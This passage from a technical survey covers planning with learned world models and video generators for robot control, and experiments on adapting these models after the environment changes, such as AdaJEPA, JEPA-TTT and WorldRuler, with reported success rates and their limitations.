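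A session can therefore be restored exactly after a shutdown, with little overhead. This doesn't show that discarded state caused the benchmark failures, since LingBot-World lost faces and objects within a single run even though its whole history was available throughout. Restoring a saved state also differs from looking away and back, because it undoes everything since the save. A burning candle, for example, would return at its old height. Lin accepts that no software can supply a memory that the model never stored, and does not claim that saving state simulates hidden events.

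One of Lin's experiments weakens the case further. With eight WorldMem sessions open at once, Lin compared software that saved everything with software that kept only the last frame of each session. The returned views resembled the starting views about equally well, with scores of 0.58 and 0.60. Lin attributes this to WorldMem relying mainly on recent frames, so that the rest of its memory bank contributed little. Saving the full state restored an identical world rather than just a plausible one, but it took twelve times as much memory. Lin ran all the tests on one graphics processor and tested no commercial service, so it remains unknown how often deployed systems lose a world in this way.

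When memory is limited, which frames are kept matters more than how many, as it did for LingBot-World. Lin ran 16 WorldMem sessions with room for only a fraction of their frames. Keeping the frames most relevant to the starting view scored 0.62, while keeping the most recently used frames scored 0.21. Allowing each session up to ten frames instead of one barely changed either score. But under lighter and more realistic traffic, keeping the most recently used frames did slightly better, scoring 0.89 against 0.84.

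Exact restoration matters most for a program that searches for a plan by trying one action, going back and trying another. If it doesn't return to exactly the same state, chance differences get mixed up with the effects of the actions. In a search with 168 branches and limited memory, the software that kept relevant frames completed all six round trips, while the software that kept recent frames completed none because it had deleted states the search still needed to branch from. For a robot, even a perfectly restored state may be out of date, because someone may have moved the ball overnight.

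## Planning and robot control with learned models

A program that tries one action in a world model, then goes back and tries another, is planning. Each trial is an interventional query. A planner makes thousands of these queries before it moves, then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Its success in the real environment therefore tests the model's predictions, and realistic images don't make up for a plan that fails.

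### From a goal to an action

Many planners use model-predictive control, which engineers developed for industrial plants in the 1970s. Suppose the household robot receives a photograph of the ball on a shelf and has to make the room match it. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the photograph into two latent states, z₁ and z_g.
2. The planner draws a few hundred random sequences of actions, each H steps long.
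3. The predictor rolls out every sequence from z₁ and returns a final latent state, ẑ_H, for each.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how far its predicted result is from the goal: cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the third and fourth steps. After several rounds, the average of the best sequences becomes the plan.
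6. The robot executes the first action, or the first few, takes a new image and starts again.

The network's weights stay the same, so a new goal requires only a new photograph. But a single plan can take many queries. For one task in *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) sample 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. Each rollout has five steps, so one plan takes 45,000 predictions.

The robot replans because prediction errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step rollout contains no error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a five-step rollout. A robot that replans every five steps still makes mistakes, but each new plan starts from an image of the actual scene.

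Replanning helps less when the model's errors are not independent. If the model wrongly predicts that a box with a hole will hold the ball, it will make the same prediction after every new image. The robot may then keep putting the ball back in the box.

### Two robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this method on real robots. They kept the encoder of Meta's video JEPA, which had learned from over a million hours of internet video, and didn't train it further. To make the new model, V-JEPA 2-AC, they added a 300-million-parameter predictor that also takes the robot's actions as input. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a Franka robot arm under human control. They included failed attempts and used no rewards or task descriptions.

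They then ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. Each arm had a single uncalibrated camera, and each goal was a photograph. For comparison, they used Octo, a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid. The success rates, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory, were:

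| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 trials per task, the smaller differences are weak evidence. The robot also placed the box more often than it grasped it, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it first. Different starting positions or chance may explain this. But the advantage over Octo on most tasks is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

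The laboratories were new, and so were the objects, according to Meta, but the type of arm was not. For the longer task of picking and placing, Assran and colleagues gave the planner the stages as three photographs: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot took four steps towards the first, ten towards the second and four towards the third. The researchers leave the same task without intermediate photographs to future work. Because the model has to infer from the image which way each command will move the arm, they also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

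One of their measurements shows how replanning compensates for an inaccurate model. They calculated the predicted cost of many possible single movements when the correct one was 10 centimetres to one side. The movement with the lowest cost went in the right direction but only about 5 centimetres. A robot that made only this movement would stop about 5 centimetres short, but one that observes its new position and replans can keep getting closer. In the three reaching tests they plotted, the arm got closer at every step and ended within 4 centimetres of its goal.

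Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it on Droid. In the second laboratory, Cosmos reached positions in 80 per cent of trials but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80 per cent of trials there and the box in 50 per cent.

In the comparison, Cosmos evaluated 800 candidate actions per movement in four minutes, while V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds. Evaluating 8,000 would have taken Cosmos about 40 minutes. Because Cosmos searched fewer candidates, the result doesn't show that its predictions are worse, but its speed limits how many queries a planner can make. With these search settings, planning the 18 movements of a pick-and-place task takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

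### A small model and nearby goals

LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues train its encoder and predictor together from images and actions, without rewards. To stop the encoder from giving every image the same latent state, they add a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, spread equally in all directions:

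loss = prediction error + λ × departure from a Gaussian

One test of LeWorldModel is Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, averaged over three training runs. DINO-WM, which uses a large image encoder trained beforehand, succeeded in 92 per cent, and PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns directly from pixels, in 78 per cent. LeWorldModel completed a plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

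Maes and colleagues tested the agent on nearby goals taken from their dataset. Each attempt started from a recorded state, and the goal was the state 25 steps later in the same recording. Every problem therefore had a known solution, and the agent had 50 steps to reach the goal. It executed each 25-step plan in full before planning again, so it made at most two plans per attempt. Success under these conditions shows that the model's short rollouts are quite accurate.

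The success rate also depended heavily on the search method, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the world model is poor. With the same model, three methods that adjust the actions step by step along the slope of the cost succeeded in 26, 67 and 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 96 per cent for sampling.

More distant goals are much harder to reach. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier JEPA planners succeeded in 10.9 per cent of attempts when the goal was 100 steps away, compared with 46.2 per cent for its own system. On tasks with a lot of contact between objects, the system raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent. It learns to propose actions as well as to predict their results, so its planner compares plausible actions instead of random ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from better proposed actions, not only from better predictions.

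### Video models in a closed loop

Few video generators accept a robot's commands directly, which makes them hard to compare as planners. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common interface that translates a plan into the input each generator requires, such as text, a camera path or low-level actions. A policy proposes several plans, the video model generates the result of each, and a second component picks the best. The agent acts on that plan, observes what happens and repeats the process.

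They tested this in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent has to recognise an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In the second, it has to find the place from which someone took a photograph. The third asks questions about a building that the agent must explore, and the fourth requires a robot arm to handle objects. With a vision-language model as the policy, the results were:

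| Environment | Policy alone | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding a photographed place | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handling objects | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The second environment is the clearest test of planning, because the agent used the generated video only to choose its route. In the first and third environments, it also used generated views as evidence for its answer. In object handling, the best of several models improved the result by four episodes out of 200, which could be chance. A weaker policy improved much more, from 24 to 44.7 per cent, but this only matched what the stronger policy achieved alone.

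Zhang and colleagues draw three conclusions. The first is that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measured visual quality with networks that predict which pictures people prefer, and controllability by how closely the predicted view matched the view after the real action. Models with higher controllability recognised more objects, while models that produced attractive pictures did not always succeed. But because the controllability score compares whole images, it also rewards models that predict the scene accurately for other reasons. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, also prioritise controllability. Under their definition, a video generator is not a world model merely because its futures are plausible, since a robot has to predict how the future depends on its actions.

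The second conclusion is that further training on recorded actions and their results helps more than a larger or newer video generator. When Zhang and colleagues increased this training from 400 to 80,000 examples, recognition rose from 60.3 to 63.3 per cent with the 14-billion-parameter generator Wan 2.1, and from 56.8 to 61.0 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter SVD. Without this training, Wan 2.1 reached 58.3 per cent, less than SVD reached with 80,000 examples.

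But the trained models in this comparison also received a panoramic view, whereas the untrained ones saw only what was in front of the agent. With only the front view, SVD scored 57.7 per cent on recognition before training and 57.9 per cent after, and it became slightly worse at finding places. Wan 2.1 still improved with the front view, from 58.3 to 62.3 per cent on recognition and from 38.2 to 48.6 per cent on finding places. Training on actions therefore helped some models considerably, but SVD's gain seems to have depended on the wider view. The best recognition result came from Runway's Gen-4, a commercial generator that had none of this extra training.

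Their third conclusion is that more computation at test time helps. With the trained SVD, recognition rose from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent when the average number of rollouts per episode increased from 3 to 11. This was a small search over plans that a policy had proposed, so the result doesn't show that a planner would keep improving if it searched thousands of arbitrary plans.

### Policies that practise inside the model

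An agent can also do its searching in advance, by learning a policy from the model's rollouts and then acting without running the model again. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy for Dreamer 4, the Minecraft model, this way, using only recordings and the model's rollouts, with no practice in the real game.

The resulting agent had to start with nothing and make a series of tools, each requiring the one before. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded data. The diamond rate is low partly because the task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. All of these goals appeared in the recordings, because the model needed examples of each to learn when to give a reward.

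This approach relies on the model even more than replanning does, because a policy that practises only inside the model receives no real images. It can keep practising an action that works only in the model, whereas a planner that chooses a bad action soon receives a real image that may expose the mistake.

### Scoring a policy without the robot

If a world model responds correctly to actions, engineers can also use it to compare policies trained elsewhere, which would spare them hundreds of trials on a real robot. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how closely policies' scores in world models agree with their scores in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator in which two robot arms handle objects.

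Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5, a widely used robot policy, on between 10 and 100 per cent of the available data, so that some versions were much better than others. Each version then acted inside a world model, which generated a new image after each action for the policy to respond to. At the end, a vision-language model judged whether the task had succeeded. They compared these scores with the success rates in the simulator.

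The scores from CtrlWorld, a model built for robot control, correlated strongly with the simulator's, while those from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less well. Both models consistently gave higher success rates than the simulator, which Shang and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting to successful recordings.

A model that overestimates every policy's success rate by a similar amount can still rank the policies correctly. An engineer could use its scores to choose between two policies, but not to decide whether either is fit for use. For example, the model might predict a 90 per cent success rate for a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The ranking is also uncertain because the correlation is based on only five policies. These policies differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, which may make them easier to rank than policies that fail in different ways.

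WorldArena also tested six models as planners. Each model received an instruction and a first image, and an added network turned its internal prediction of the future into robot commands, without comparing many actions. These systems succeeded in 1 to 35 per cent of attempts on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. The ordinary π0.5 policy succeeded in 77 and 66 per cent of attempts on the same tasks.

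An overall video-quality score had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings of the videos but only 0.36 with planning success. With six planners, a correlation of 0.36 is hard to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that better video does not improve planning, but it gives no reason to choose a planner based on the quality of its video.

### How planners exploit errors

A model that is accurate on typical actions can still lead a planner to choose poor ones. The planner searches for actions with the best predicted results rather than typical actions, and some predictions look good only because they are wrong.

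Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 would work, and the model classifies each plan correctly 98 per cent of the time. It will accept about 10 of the plans that work and about 20 of the 990 that don't. A planner that picks one of the accepted plans at random will therefore fail about two times in three, even though the model is 98 per cent accurate. A longer search may raise the failure rate if the most extreme predictions are also the least accurate.

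Robot video models make this more likely because many of their errors show failed actions as successful. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that models such as Cosmos-Predict 2 often show a robot grasping an object when its gripper just misses. They attribute this to the training data, since most robot recordings show successful attempts. A model trained on few near misses may not learn to distinguish them from grasps, so a policy trained inside it can earn reward for just missing an object.

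Liu and colleagues responded by collecting near misses as well as successes, and trained their model to predict the reward along with the video. On eight tasks, the generated video showed the correct outcome, success or failure, in an average of 88.5 per cent of cases. Policies trained in this model improved by 12.7 percentage points on a set of simulated tasks, and by 23.4 and 13.3 points on two tasks with a real robot. An imperfect model can therefore be useful for training if it predicts enough of the relevant failures correctly. They also warn that a fixed model can become less reliable as the policy improves and starts to make different mistakes, so they update the model between rounds of training.

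Earlier research on MuZero showed that a model's accuracy can depend on the policy that uses it. MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model predicts rewards, the value of positions and the moves its own policy would favour, but it isn't trained to reproduce the board or the screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that such models estimated a policy's performance less accurately the more that policy differed from the ones that had collected the training data. Planning could still help MuZero, because its search favours moves that its own policy rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those. The Pong experiments of 2026 found a similar weakness in newer world models, which made errors when a separately trained policy used them.

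Engineers can reduce exploitation by limiting which plans the planner can test. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data. World-in-World evaluates only plans that a policy proposes, and LeWAM samples from a learned set of plausible actions. These limits keep queries to cases where the model is more likely to be right. They also rule out unusual plans, which may be the only ones that work when the usual plan fails.

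### What a successful plan shows

If a robot reaches its goal, the model's answers to the planner's queries were good enough to find a workable action, but they may still have been quite inaccurate. V-JEPA 2-AC got the size of a movement wrong by half, and replanning made up for the error. The planner can succeed even if every predicted cost is wrong, as long as the costs rank actions in roughly the right order.

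The queries may also be narrower than one would expect from the task. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2-AC predicted only one step ahead. Its success at picking up and placing a cup therefore shows that it can predict the result of the next movement and identify which result looks more like the next photograph, but not that it could have predicted the whole sequence.

Planning tests also don't show whether a model holds facts that the goal does not depend on. LeWorldModel performed nearly as well as DINO-WM on a simulated task in which an arm moves a cube to a target location. When Maes and colleagues used a probe to read the cube's position from the latent state, its answers had a correlation of 0.999 with the truth, but the correlation for the cube's orientation was only 0.16. The same model would probably do badly at turning the cube to face a certain way, because the latent states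 of a correctly and a wrongly turned cube would be hard to distinguish.

Planning failures are just as hard to interpret. In a simple environment with two rooms joined by a door, LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM, although probes recovered the agent's position equally well from both. DINO-WM also planned better than LeWorldModel there, even though a linear probe recovered the position much less accurately from its latent states. Maes and colleagues suggest that the problem was the predictor or the planning procedure, not the information in the latent state. To find out which, an investigator would have to replace the predictor with the true simulator and see whether the planner still failed.

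Most of these tests used goals that the training recordings contained or closely resembled, and the environment responded to actions as it had in the recordings. A planner can do well under these conditions with a model that is accurate only near familiar behaviour. Goals outside the recordings, or changes to the environment such as a new hole in a box, would require different queries.

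## Experiments that change the environment after training

If a box gets a hole after a robot's world model has been trained, the model needs correcting. To study this, researchers train a model in one environment, change the environment, and measure how well the agent then performs. A change in how the environment responds to actions is called a dynamics shift.

An agent's score can recover even when the correction is a poor one, so it helps to apply four separate tests:

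1. How much new experience does the correction take? The ball might have to fall out once or a thousand times.
2. Does it spread to related predictions, such as those about a second ball in the same box?
3. Do unrelated predictions, such as those about undamaged boxes, stay intact?
4. Does it last into the next episode? An episode is one attempt at a task, after which the environment returns to a starting state.

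### Old records that contradict new ones

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) experiments in 2020, borrowing the idea from neuroscientists' tests of planning in rodents and humans. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a simpler version. Two places, T1 and T2, end the episode and give a reward. At first T1 gives the better reward, and the agent learns to go there from almost anywhere. The experimenters then change the rewards so that T2 is better, but they start every training episode in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave. The agent receives the new reward at T1 but gets no other signal that anything has changed.

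Finally, the experimenters freeze the agent's weights and start it elsewhere. An agent with a good model should combine the new reward at T1 with what it learned earlier about reaching T2, and head for T2. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn latent world models, adapted poorly.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) traces the failure to the replay buffer, the store of past experience these agents train on. A typical buffer discards its oldest records first. Suppose the household robot's buffer holds 900 old records of the box keeping its ball and 100 recent ones of the ball falling out. A network trained on all of them will predict a 10 per cent chance that the ball falls out, although it now falls out every time. A much smaller buffer would discard the 900 old records sooner. But if the robot has recently handled only this box, that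 buffer would also lose every record of stairs and doors, and further training could erode what the network had learned about them.

The remedy is to delete only the old records that are close to new ones. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep-learning version of the classic model-based method Dyna all adapted. The method needs a suitable measure of how close situations are to each other. If the measure treats all boxes as close, the robot loses its records of intact boxes. If it treats two views of the same box as unrelated, contradictory records remain.

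LoCA mainly tests spread, because the agent has to change its behaviour in places it has not revisited. It also tests whether the agent retains one piece of unrelated knowledge, the way to T2. It hardly tests speed, since agents get as much training as they need. The original version changes only the reward, not how the environment responds to actions. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds two harder versions, one with random rewards and one in which the transitions change as well.

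### Corrections held in context

The fastest of the newer methods changes no weights after training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, present a world model that reads the last 64 steps of a robot's states and actions and predicts the next 40 steps, or two seconds, without further observations. It works on measurements such as joint angles and velocities, not on images. It contains three predictors, called experts, whose weights stay fixed. After each observed step, the system compares every expert's prediction with the actual result and uses the error to update three things:

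- the share that each expert contributes to the forecast;
- a fast correction for each expert, which loses 20 per cent of its strength at every step;
- a slow correction for each expert, which accumulates errors and doesn't fade by itself.

This lets the system respond differently to brief disturbances and lasting changes. If someone knocks the arm, the fast correction responds and then dies away, but if the arm picks up a heavy load, the errors continue and the slow correction grows. On two simulated arms and a hopping robot, the slow correction moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before, but no farther after a brief disturbance.

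The experiments disabled joints and changed payloads, friction, motor strength and gravity. After a lasting change, the model's forecast error fell by 59 per cent within four steps, or 0.2 seconds, compared with 49 per cent for the strongest of ten other models. Its average error over short and long forecasts was 16 to 34 per cent lower than the best competitor's on each of five simulated datasets. In a planning test in which a simulated runner's joints failed, the model averaged a return of 93.1, compared with 79.3 for the next best.

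The system adapts this quickly partly because its training sequences already contained changes of the same kinds. When Zhang and colleagues set gravity, damping and body mass outside the range used in training, its lead over the best competitor was about 6 per cent, compared with 16 per cent inside the range. A kind of change that training never included might be harder still. The system also clears its corrections before reading each new context, so it has to infer even a lasting change again from the latest 64 steps.

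### One gradient step after each action

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, store the correction in the weights of a JEPA. Every action a planner executes produces a new example, because the model has predicted the next latent state and the camera then shows the real result. AdaJEPA uses these examples to update the model between one plan and the next:

1. At the start of an episode, load the trained encoder E and predictor F, and start with an empty buffer B.
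2. Encode the current image and the goal image, and search for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal.
3. Execute the first short block of actions, aₜ, and observe the next image, oₜ₊₁.
4. Add (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) to B. If B now holds more than five entries, drop the oldest.
5. Compute the average prediction error over the buffer, L = (1/|B|) Σ ‖F(E(oᵢ), aᵢ) − E(oᵢ₊₁)‖².
6. Take one gradient step, Ω ← Ω − η∇L, where Ω is the set of weights that may change and η is the step size.
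7. Return to step 2 with the updated model, until the agent reaches the goal or has used up its attempts (20 in most tests).
8. Discard the changes before the next episode.

Step 6 treats E(oᵢ₊₁) as a constant, which discourages the network from reducing the error by making all latent states alike. Ω normally consists of the last layers of the encoder and predictor. The update adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning, which takes 0.24 to 9.6 seconds depending on the model and search method.

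One set of tests used a simulated agent that moves through a maze. With a planner that samples many action sequences, the success rates were:

| Change after training | No adaptation | AdaJEPA, last predictor layer | AdaJEPA, first predictor layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Agent's mass cut to a fifth | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Damping increased 20 times | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
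| New maze layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

The gains under changed physics are small for tests of 150 episodes each, but the original model already performed well there, so there was little to repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may infer the new physics from the three frames it receives as context. The gain on new mazes is much clearer, but it depends on which layers the update changes.

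AdaJEPA also raised success rates when the environment had not changed. On a task in which the agent pushes blocks of various shapes, it raised success by more than 20 percentage points on shapes from the training data. When the model was trained on only 1,000 recordings of one shape, adaptation raised success from 28.1 to 60.8 per cent. An unadapted model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5 per cent. Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from making up for limited training rather than from learning that the world has changed.

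A decoder turned the adapted model's latent predictions into pictures. When the agent pushed a block of an unfamiliar shape, the pictures often showed a similar shape from the training data. The update improved the plans but did not give the model an accurate representation of the new object.

### A small module around a frozen model

Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small network to correct the predictions. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ReDRAW to learn a correction to a frozen model's latent dynamics from a small set of recordings made in the changed environment. They report that ReDRAW keeps performing well over many updates because the correction is too simple to overfit. They add that this simplicity may also limit it to learning conceptually simple changes when data is scarce. Such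 changes probably include a motor that always pulls slightly to the left, but may not include a hole that matters only when something small is in one particular box.

Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, learn such corrections while the agent acts, using AdaJEPA's loop. They place small modules on both sides of the predictor. Leaving out a separate correction for the agent's own position and speed, the calculation is

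z′ₜ = zₜ + r₁(zₜ)

u′ₜ = uₜ + r₂(uₜ, pₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = F(z′ₜ, u′ₜ)

corrected prediction = ẑₜ₊₁ + r₃(ẑₜ₊₁)

Here u is the encoded action, p is the encoded position and speed, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the modules, which initially add almost nothing. The modules have about 100,000 adjustable weights in total, 1 to 3 per cent of the number that AdaJEPA updates. The computation doesn't fall in proportion, because training the modules in front of the predictor still requires gradients through the whole predictor.

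Over 21 conditions, average success rose from 49.2 to 65.0 per cent, compared with 63.4 and 68.2 per cent for two versions of AdaJEPA. The average includes blurred images, recoloured objects and conditions with no change at all. Restricting the comparison to changes in physics, with the unchanged environments for reference, gives a more mixed result:

| Condition | No adaptation | AdaJEPA, first predictor layer | Sandwich-Residuals |
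|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no change | 80.8% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| Maze, damping × 50 | 46.4% | 59.2% | 66.0% |
| Maze, density × 0.2 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Maze, density × 10 | 38.0% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Pushing a T, no change | 62.0% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Pushing a T, controller gain × 2 | 53.2% | 91.2% | 88.4% |

In the pushing task, the modules raised success by 35 points when the agent's controller changed and by 16 points when nothing changed, so perhaps half of the larger gain came from adapting to the change. Neither method helped much when the agent was ten times as dense. Such a heavy agent may be unable to reach some goals in the time allowed, and the experiment did not include a planner with perfect predictions, which would have shown how many goals were reachable.

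On a harder task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the modules raised average success from 58.7 to 60.0 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Soni and colleagues describe the modules as compensators that need only make the old model useful for planning, and do not claim that they recover the true new dynamics. The modules return to their starting values after every episode, and the researchers propose keeping them for longer in future work.

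### Updates that last across episodes

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) carry the updated predictor from one episode to the next, so the agent does not have to relearn the same change in its environment each time. They leave the encoder unchanged, store all experience since the change in a buffer, and train the predictor on random samples from it. The planner scores predicted futures using a separate network, trained beforehand to estimate the task score from a latent state. The agent therefore needs neither a goal image nor rewards while it adapts.

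The eight shifts are severe. In one, the environment rotates every command by 90 degrees. In another, the agent moves normally, but the block it pushes slides at right angles to the expected direction. A third delays each command by one step and swaps the axes, so that a command to move along one axis acts on another.

After every 50 episodes, the experimenters tested the model on 100 separate episodes. The table gives the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the shifts. The last column is for a new model trained on 3,000 recorded episodes from the changed environment.

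| Shift | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T, commands turned | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pushing a T, block slides sideways | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two rooms, commands turned by an amount that varies with position | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two-jointed arm, commands turned by an amount that varies with the joint angles | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
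| Robot arm, directions swapped and delayed | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average of all eight shifts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The improvement took 500 episodes, or 25,000 simulated steps in most tasks and 150,000 in the pushing task. AdaJEPA had to start again each episode, so its low scores mainly show that one episode is too short for shifts of this size. Zhang and colleagues also had to modify it to work without goal images.

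Two versions of the method differed only in whether they kept their updated weights from one episode to the next. Both made the same number of updates, each using only data from the current episode. The version that kept its weights reached an average best score of 0.73, compared with 0.29 for the version that reset them. This is strong evidence that a correction can accumulate in the weights of a latent world model and survive into later episodes.

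The study also provides some evidence of spread, since the model learned something about the new dynamics that held beyond the situations it had practised. On recorded trajectories outside the adaptation data, the error of five-step predictions fell by 83 per cent on average, and the 100 test episodes came from separate random seeds. But the same shift governed both the practice and test situations, so the test is easier than inferring, after a ball falls out of the box, that water will leak from it too.

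### A rule outside the network

The remaining approach states the correction explicitly. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRuler*, connect a video generator to a graph that lists objects, their properties and rules for changing them. A user can specify, for example, that a switch opens a gate somewhere else. A program works out which rules apply after each action and updates the properties:

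new state = Execute(old state, action, observed events)

The system links each object in the graph to a region of the picture. While the generator removes noise from the video, a small network reads the object's properties from that region and changes the latent values wherever those properties don't match the graph. If a gate opened while out of view, the generator should draw it open when it first appears.

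A new rule requires no new observations of the world, but the small network had to be trained beforehand on 2,900 pairs of simulated videos, one with a rule switched on and one with it off. While running, the system also depends on networks that outline objects, estimate their depth and check what the video shows.

In simulated indoor scenes, the generator alone showed the required effect in 18 per cent of rule events, compared with 58 per cent for the full system. In scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the figures were 35 and 51 per cent. Some indoor tasks chained rules together in several stages. The full system completed every stage in 53 per cent of these tasks, and the generator alone in 11 per cent. This is only a limited test of whether a change spreads to its consequences, because the consequences were themselves written as rules. For example, if a user writes that the ball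 falls through the hole, the graph contains nothing about water unless somebody adds it.

Zhai and colleagues also tested saving and loading. A saved file holds the rules, the state of every object and the progress of each rule, so the correction can last as long as the file. After loading a file, the system averaged 54 out of 100 for carrying out rules, compared with 49 when it received only the last image and the text of the rules.

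### What happens to the other boxes

The studies cover the four tests unevenly:

| System | New experience | Related predictions | Unrelated predictions | Next episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in LoCA | As much as needed | Tested | Partly tested | Lasts |
| ε-WM | A few steps | Not tested separately | Not tested | Cleared |
| AdaJEPA | Up to 20 rounds in most tests | Not tested separately | Not tested | Cleared |
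| Sandwich-Residuals | Up to 20 rounds | Not tested separately | Not tested | Cleared |
| JEPA-TTT | 500 episodes | Partly tested | Not tested | Lasts |
| WorldRuler | None, but a written rule | Tested for written rules | Tested | Lasts if saved |

The third test, locality, is whether an edit leaves unrelated objects and properties intact, and it is the most neglected. Among the newer systems, only WorldRuler has been tested for it directly, and it scored only 29 out of 100 in indoor scenes. It scored 17 without the network that edits the latent values, so the editing itself does not seem to be the main cause of the unwanted changes. The scores may be somewhat too low because a vision-language model judged the videos and uncertain answers earned no credit.

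For methods that update weights, a small calculation shows why locality can't be taken for granted. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a ball falls out as w₁ + w₂ for the damaged box and as w₁ for every other box. The first weight represents what all boxes have in common, and the second what is special about this one. Both start at 0. The ball falls out once, and the predictor takes a gradient step on half the squared error with step size 0.5:

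w₁ ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

w₂ ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

The prediction for the damaged box is now 1, which is correct, but the prediction for every intact box has risen to 0.5. Training on records of intact boxes as well would push w₁ back towards 0 and leave w₂ to account for the hole. The remedy from the LoCA experiments keeps such records because it deletes only those near the change. AdaJEPA's buffer contains only the last five transitions, and JEPA-TTT's contains only experience since the change, so neither includes older data that would keep other predictions from changing.

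Real networks have many more weights, and the side effects may be smaller or larger than in this example. Xie and Alanwar's retraining biased V-JEPA 2's predictor, which is some reason for concern. Removing a separate module restores the old model exactly, but while the module is active, it can alter every prediction, including those about intact boxes.

JEPA-TTT acknowledges that its updates may damage predictions about the original environment, and that it did not test for this. Most of its shifts would be a poor test of whether a correction stays local, because they affect almost every command. The block that slides sideways is an exception, since the agent's own movement stays normal until it touches the block. Measuring prediction errors separately with and without contact would show whether the correction changed only the predictions that involve contact.

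### Inserting a single stated fact

A person told once that a box has a hole will work out many of the consequences. None of these experiments inserts a single stated fact into the weights of a video-trained model and then applies the four tests.

AdaJEPA and JEPA-TTT learn only from observed transitions, so they can't take in a statement such as "the box has a hole". A transition can also have several explanations. If a ball carried in a box ends up on the floor, the box may have a hole, its lid may have been loose or the carrier may have tipped it, and each explanation implies something different about the next ball. The prediction error measures how wrong the model was about this event, but doesn't identify the right explanation.

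WorldRuler comes closest, since a user can state a rule about one object and the system will apply it from then on. But the rule is stored in the graph, not in the generator's weights, so without the graph the generator would go back to drawing whatever its training made likely. This hardly matters in a game, but it matters more for a planner that queries the network about thousands of possible actions, because many of their consequences would not be in the graph.

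A user could also describe the hole in a video generator's text prompt, but would have to repeat the description in each new session. The model also might not follow the prompt, as the low scores in World Reasoning Arena for commands that change the environment showed.

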